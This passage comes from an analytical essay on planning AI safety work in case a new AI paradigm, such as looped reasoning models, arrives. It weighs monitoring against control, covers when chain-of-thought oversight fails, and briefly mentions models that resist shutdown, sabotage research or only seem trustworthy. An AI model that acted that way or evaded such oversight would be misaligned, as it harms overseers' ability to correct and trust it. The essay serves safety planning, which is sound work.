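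That body would need much better access than Astra's evaluators had. Apollo Research tested the model for three days and could see its chain of thought on only two. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than the immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning. An evaluator who can't compare consecutive models has little chance of noticing a trend early. Better access is possible, since developers have already shared internal models and their raw reasoning with the nonprofit METR.

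Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat their audit with this kind of access. Embedded evaluators could learn about a new design before training started and examine models that a company never intended to release. Their contracts would have to let them warn regulators, and perhaps other developers, that a supporting property was about to weaken, or their knowledge would help only the company that already had it.

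## How to divide effort before knowing whether a change is coming

Even the earliest warning of a change will come after planners have spent much of their money and staff time. Some of the most durable work, such as security, takes years, so they can't wait for a warning to start it. They have to divide their effort between today's models and whatever might replace them before they know whether or when a replacement will come.

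### How likely a change is

Shah and colleagues give three reasons for expecting the current paradigm to keep its lead.

The first is its head start. The computing power used in frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year for 14 years. Companies have built data centres around present methods, and universities have trained people in those methods. A new paradigm couldn't use these assets as efficiently.

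The second is that companies have little incentive to switch while present methods keep improving. Research into an unproven alternative is riskier, takes longer to pay off, and could make existing investments worthless if it succeeded. Shah and colleagues also give the counterargument that companies will have more reason to look for something cheaper if frontier training keeps getting more expensive.

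Their third reason is that they knew of no alternative that came close to competing. Challengers exist, but they are small. The Paris start-up Arlequin AI raised €28 million for an architecture meant to go beyond language models (Butcher, *France’s Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture*, 2026). Another start-up, Accelerated Understanding, says it has developed a different type of AI model (AsiaOne, *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, 2026). Shah and colleagues estimate that scaling up present methods until 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, thousands of times what Arlequin raised.

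These are good reasons to expect continuity in DeepMind's broad sense. Shah and colleagues name AI that barely uses learning and digital copies of human minds as the alternatives that would break their assumption. But the same engineers could build a looped transformer, or a model that keeps learning after release, and run it on the same chips, so the head start does little to prevent such a change. OpenAI apparently adopted recurrent depth while ordinary scaling was still working.

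Automated AI research could also weaken the first two reasons. An automated researcher doesn't need years of retraining to work on an unfamiliar method, and long-term projects become more attractive when skilled labour is cheap. If AI companies have 10,000 automated researchers in 2028, the low end of the forecast in *What's the short timeline plan?*, they could assign 1% of them to unlikely ideas, which would mean a hundred looking for a new paradigm full-time.

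Today's methods suit a world with plenty of computing power and few experts, because gradient descent needs little human attention for each thing a model learns. If expert labour became cheap and plentiful, different methods might work best. For example, AIs might build a successor by carefully adjusting its weights piece by piece. But automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and the leading companies own most of the suitable ones. A new paradigm therefore seems more likely to come from one of those companies, or to end up there quickly, than to displace them.

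*New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a rough way to put a number on the chance of a change. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. In the version that fits the post's figures, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*a* + *t*).

The chance of another advance can be estimated from the age of the last one of similar size. Transformers are nine years old, which gives a 25% chance that something equally revolutionary arrives within three years. The chance is 16% for an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, and 60% for one as large as long chains of thought, which it dates to 2024. The answer therefore depends mostly on how big a change has to be to count. The post expects progress to be faster than these estimates suggest, because the number of researchers is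 growing and AIs will soon add to it.

It also predicts that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stalled, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, then scale up whichever one worked. Planners would get very little notice of a change like that.

### Before or after AI takes over safety research

In an online comment thread, two alignment researchers debated when a paradigm shift in AI would come. One thought it obvious that a shift would overturn much of today's safety work before superintelligence. The open question was whether this would happen before or after AI took over most of the research.

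The critic saw no clear need for a new paradigm before people could hand all technical and strategic work to AIs that were better at it. People could decide whether to trust those AIs based on evidence such as how good the AIs' judgement was, without necessarily checking whether their alignment research would apply to later systems.

The first researcher answered that people would then accept "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. An AI might propose an alignment method that works on systems like itself but fails on the next kind, and reviewers who understood only present systems wouldn't notice. To hand over the work safely, people would have to recognise slop and make sure that each generation of AI kept the next one aligned. The first researcher thinks these problems are already the core of aligning superintelligence.

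The critic thought that careful use of current methods might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to about 25%, or possibly much lower. Developers could also deliberately stay with deep learning, even if another approach was more competitive, so that their safety tools still applied. The first researcher accepted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen.

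A 25% risk of disaster is still high, and that is the more optimistic side's estimate. But on the critic's view, a near-term plan only has to produce trustworthy automated researchers, so its paradigm-specific parts need to last only until those researchers take over. The relevant probability is then the chance of a change before the handover, which could be much lower than the chance of one by 2035. The first researcher's argument is still a reason to keep some people working on more general questions, because somebody will have to judge what the AIs propose.

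### A simple model

Suppose that paradigm-specific work is worth 10 if the paradigm holds and 1 if it doesn't, while robust work is worth 6 either way. These values are invented. If the chance of a change is *p*, specific work has an expected value of

10(1 − *p*) + *p* = 10 − 9*p*.

This is more than 6 as long as *p* is below 4/9, or about 44%. So a planner who had to choose one kind of work would choose the specific kind even if the chance of a change were 40%.

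Few planners have to make an all-or-nothing choice, and the first people assigned to a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose instead that returns grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort gives twice the result. If a fraction *x* goes to specific work, the total expected value is

(10 − 9*p*)√*x* + 6√(1 − *x*),

and the best choice of *x* is (10 − 9*p*)² / ((10 − 9*p*)² + 36).

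| Chance of a change | Best all-or-nothing choice | Best share for specific work with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Specific | 74% |
| 20% | Specific | 65% |
| 44% | Either | 50% |
| 50% | Robust | 46% |
| 80% | Robust | 18% |

A planner who splits the effort doesn't need a very accurate forecast. Someone who thinks the chance of a change is 20% when it is really 50% will put 65% of the effort into specific work instead of 46%, and lose only about 2% of the achievable value. Putting all the effort into specific work would lose about a third of that value.

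Nobody knows how much a given amount of safety research achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a frontier laboratory whose last system, without protection, has a danger about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the research is less productive than hoped, staying within the same limit can require years of delay. This uncertainty affects how much a company should spend on safety in total, but not the split in the simple model, because multiplying the values 10, 1 and 6 by the same number leaves the best share unchanged.

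The assumption that robust work is always worth 6 is more of a problem, because continual learning or a cheap training method could make work on testing, security and governance less useful. Suppose that half of all possible changes reduce the value of robust work to 2, so that its expected value is 6 − 2*p*. Specific work is then the better all-or-nothing choice until *p* reaches 4/7, or 57%. At a 50% chance of a change, the best share of effort for specific work rises from 46% to 55%. Planners who trust the common sorting too much can therefore put too much effort into supposedly durable work.

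The model also adds up the value of each piece of work. But safeguards against the same disaster partly replace one another, and a backup adds little if it fails when the others do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. The methods that need the fewest resources, including training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses, partly because they all rely on the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly uncertain, but a change to that sequence could make several methods fail at once.

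Suppose a company has three safeguards designed for language models, and only one needs to work. Each fails 20% of the time while the paradigm holds, independently of the others, and all three fail if it changes. With a 20% chance of a change, the chance that all three fail is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 20.6%.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind lowers this only to 20.1%. A robust safeguard that fails 40% of the time, whether or not the paradigm changes, lowers it to 8.3%. The robust safeguard fails twice as often as the other while the paradigm holds, but adding it helps far more. A planner with no robust safeguard should therefore want one more than the simple model implies.

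### Four ways to hedge

Planners can also prepare in ways that don't fit neatly into either kind of work.

| Hedge | What it costs now | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Branches fixed in advance | Keeping a second defence ready | A change that no branch covers |
| Breadth-first plans | Developing several measures at once | A condition that all the measures secretly share |
| Preserving the present paradigm | Slower or more expensive models | A competitor that doesn't preserve it |
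| Trusted present models as helpers | Alignment work on today's models | Models that only seem trustworthy |

#### Branches fixed in advance

Hobbhahn's plan already has two branches. Its main defence is monitoring while reasoning stays legible and faithful, and control if it doesn't. The other approach is the backup in each case, so a company would develop both from the start.

This takes work in advance, because a company that only wrote the second branch into its plan would have nothing to switch to when monitoring failed. Hobbhahn wants about a hundred times as much control research as Redwood Research had been doing, and wants AI companies to apply it to their frontier models.

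Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed something similar in *The Checklist* (2024). A developer would maintain a few detailed safety cases for different situations it might face, and choose research by how likely it was to contribute to one of them. Dung and Mai suggest keeping whole alignment methods in reserve. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist being switched off, developers could change to a training method that made this less likely.

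Branches in a plan are most valuable when planners are most uncertain. In the simple model, someone who could wait to learn whether the paradigm held would choose specific work if it did and robust work if it didn't, for an expected value of 10 − 4*p*. At a 44% chance of a change (*p* = 0.44), that is about 8.2, compared with 6 for the best choice made in advance. At 5%, waiting adds only 0.25. When the odds are fairly even, it is therefore worth paying extra for staff who can move between projects and for research that would narrow the uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends such research to funders.

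Hobbhahn's two branches cover the loss of only one supporting property. A company would need others for continual learning and for collectives.

#### Breadth-first plans

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans in which every step has to succeed. The post lists eight conditions behind DeepMind's plan:

- Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace.
- There is enough time to develop safeguards after new capabilities appear.
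- Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities.
- The AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or any misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
- The company spends enough computing power on safety instead of something more profitable.
- An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to human survival.
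- An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only 43% (0.9⁸). The list leaves out the assumption that the paradigm will continue, and adding it as a ninth condition at 90% would lower the chance to 39%.

A breadth-first plan takes several actions that rely on different conditions. The first might need only condition A, the second only B, and the third only C. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one action would work. The fifth condition in the list already has some of this breadth, because any of three possibilities would satisfy it.

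The post calls Barnett and Scher's four governance scenarios the broadest published plan. According to the post, their report favours a halt because a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But counting conditions can mislead. A halt works only if dangerous AI requires large numbers of chips, and the same event that ended the language-model paradigm could make that condition fail. The post does acknowledge that plans should be judged by the chance that all their conditions hold together.

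The parts of a broad plan also have to work together. Dung and Mai point out that some alignment methods can be added to a model that already has most of its abilities, while others assume that the model learns its abilities and values together. A company can't always combine the two kinds in one system. One promising pair is AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and representation engineering, which finds and changes the activation patterns behind particular behaviour. They have mostly different weaknesses, though both could fail if a model applied its training in dangerous ways to new situations. Debate also hasn't yet been shown to work in practice.

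#### Paying to preserve the present paradigm

Hobbhahn would pay up to twice as much for preservation in ordinary uses and up to five times as much in high-stakes ones. This is equivalent to giving up savings of up to 50% in ordinary uses and 80% in high-stakes ones. Kahn reports savings of 50–90% for looping. If those savings applied to running frontier models, a company that refused to use looping would pay between 2 and 10 times as much.

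The cost may be much smaller. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* read the paper on the largest published looped model as showing about a 30% gain in speed. A company that gave up that gain would pay about 1.3 times as much, well within either limit. OpenAI's decision to limit looping suggests that a large company will accept some such cost.

Limits of this kind can be easy to reverse. The same post warns that a company might be able to increase the number of loops with little or no further training. Researchers trained the open model Huginn with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64. A developer who promised to use only a few loops could break that promise much faster than one who would have to train a new model.

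OpenAI found that better pretraining also weakens monitoring, so preserving the architecture isn't enough either. A company would have to set its limit on the property that overseers need and accept whatever it lost as a result. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) takes the stricter position that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them.

#### Trusted present models as helpers

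Aligning current models can be useful even if none of the methods carry over, because these models will probably help build their successors. Trustworthy models could generate training data for the new system, adapt old safeguards to it, and look for flaws in its training.

To align its successor, a model must have no hidden aims, do its best on work that people can't easily check, and not claim to have succeeded when it hasn't. Shah and colleagues make a related distinction between their two lines of defence. An aligned model will try to align the next one well, whereas monitoring and restrictions may only stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm. Those measures can't make it do good research, and sabotage in novel research may be hard to detect. A plan that relied entirely on controlling untrusted models would therefore lose most of this hedge.

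Human understanding might matter more once AIs can help with research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* considers whether human and AI effort add, so that people contribute little once AIs do most of the work, or multiply, so that human understanding determines how much use people can make of the AIs. Suppose people contribute 1 unit and AIs 100. Doubling the human contribution raises the total from 101 to 102 if the efforts add, but from 100 to 200 if they multiply. The post concludes that if they multiply, people should start now on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

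Suppose this kind of indirect help raises the after-change value of paradigm-specific work from 1 to 4 in the simple model. The expected value of that work becomes 10 − 6*p*, making it the better all-or-nothing choice until a change is 67% likely. With square-root returns and a 50% chance of a change, the best share of effort to give it rises from 46% to 58%. Work that makes present models honest and diligent may deserve this higher value, but a probe that fits only one model's activations probably doesn't.

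### Objections to hedging

A company with two years left might achieve nothing by spreading its staff over ten projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. The square-root model leaves out this problem because it treats the first small amount of effort as the most productive. If a project achieved nothing with less than 60% of the budget, a company could fund only one and would again face the all-or-nothing choice.

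That is a good argument for each team to concentrate on one thing, but teams can choose different things. Funders and governments are better placed than a single laboratory to make sure that somebody covers each possibility. A short deadline also doesn't always favour short-lived work. *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* describes start-ups that had about two years to succeed and replaced most of their code within one. Their knowledge of their users was still useful after the code was replaced, so it often made sense to spend the first year learning about users.

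Work that would survive a change in how AI is built may be too general to stop any particular system from doing harm. This risk is greater for theory than for security or testing, which also protect present models. *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* defends theory with an example from physics. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of classical physics implies a conserved quantity. The principle still held in quantum mechanics, although her proof didn't apply there, and principles like it helped physicists find the new theory.

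The example is encouraging, but principles that good are rare, and the post's main test for recognising one in advance is a researcher's instinct. Its more practical advice is to look for tools that work on at least two kinds of network, such as image and language models. Researchers can already test tools this way on looped and state-space models. If theoretical work turned out to be worth 3 instead of 6, putting all effort into specific work would be better than putting it all into theoretical work until a change was 78% likely. A disappointing test result should therefore shift a lot of effort towards specific work.

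Competition is the main threat to preservation. Dung and Mai point out that building only 2010-level AI, which couldn't cause a catastrophe, isn't a realistic safety proposal because too many people want something better. They doubt private laboratories will pay for expensive safety methods, but suggest publicly funded projects could. Hobbhahn admits a similar weakness in the short-timeline plan: a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

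One company can't preserve the paradigm alone, even if it keeps its promise. If five leading developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a limit, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did. Stated good intentions haven't been enough so far. TNW notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report changes like the one in Astra. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development needed to slow down, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes acting on this as harder.

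A developer that cares about safety might be among the first to switch. Bowman argues that a laboratory that misses "a transformative paradigm shift" loses most of its opportunity to contribute, because its safety work depends on access to frontier technology. He therefore says staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority in the preparation period, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. If every careful developer reasoned this way, none of them would delay the change for long. But a developer can study a new design in small experiments without putting it into a frontier model. Those experiments would keep its researchers from falling far behind and let them find out which safeguards the design breaks before anyone scales it up.

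Finally, better-aligned models could bring the change sooner, since a model that people trust is also more useful for inventing its replacement. Suppose that alignment work raised the chance of a change before the handover from 20% to 35%. In the simple model with its original values, the expected value of paradigm-specific work would fall from 8.2 to 6.85, and the best share of effort to give it would fall from 65% to 57%. If all effort had to go to one kind of work, paradigm-specific work would still be the better choice at 35%, but not at 45%. These figures count only the safety work that a change would waste and leave out the danger from the new system itself.

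It is unclear how much safety work adds to the acceleration, because companies will make their models useful for research anyway. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that it is important to learn how much safety research advances capabilities, because this affects how much of a laboratory's computing power a regulator can reasonably direct to safety. A company also has some influence over the balance between safety and capability research, because it decides what its automated researchers work on. It could have them rebuild the monitors and tests for a new design before it lets them train a large version.
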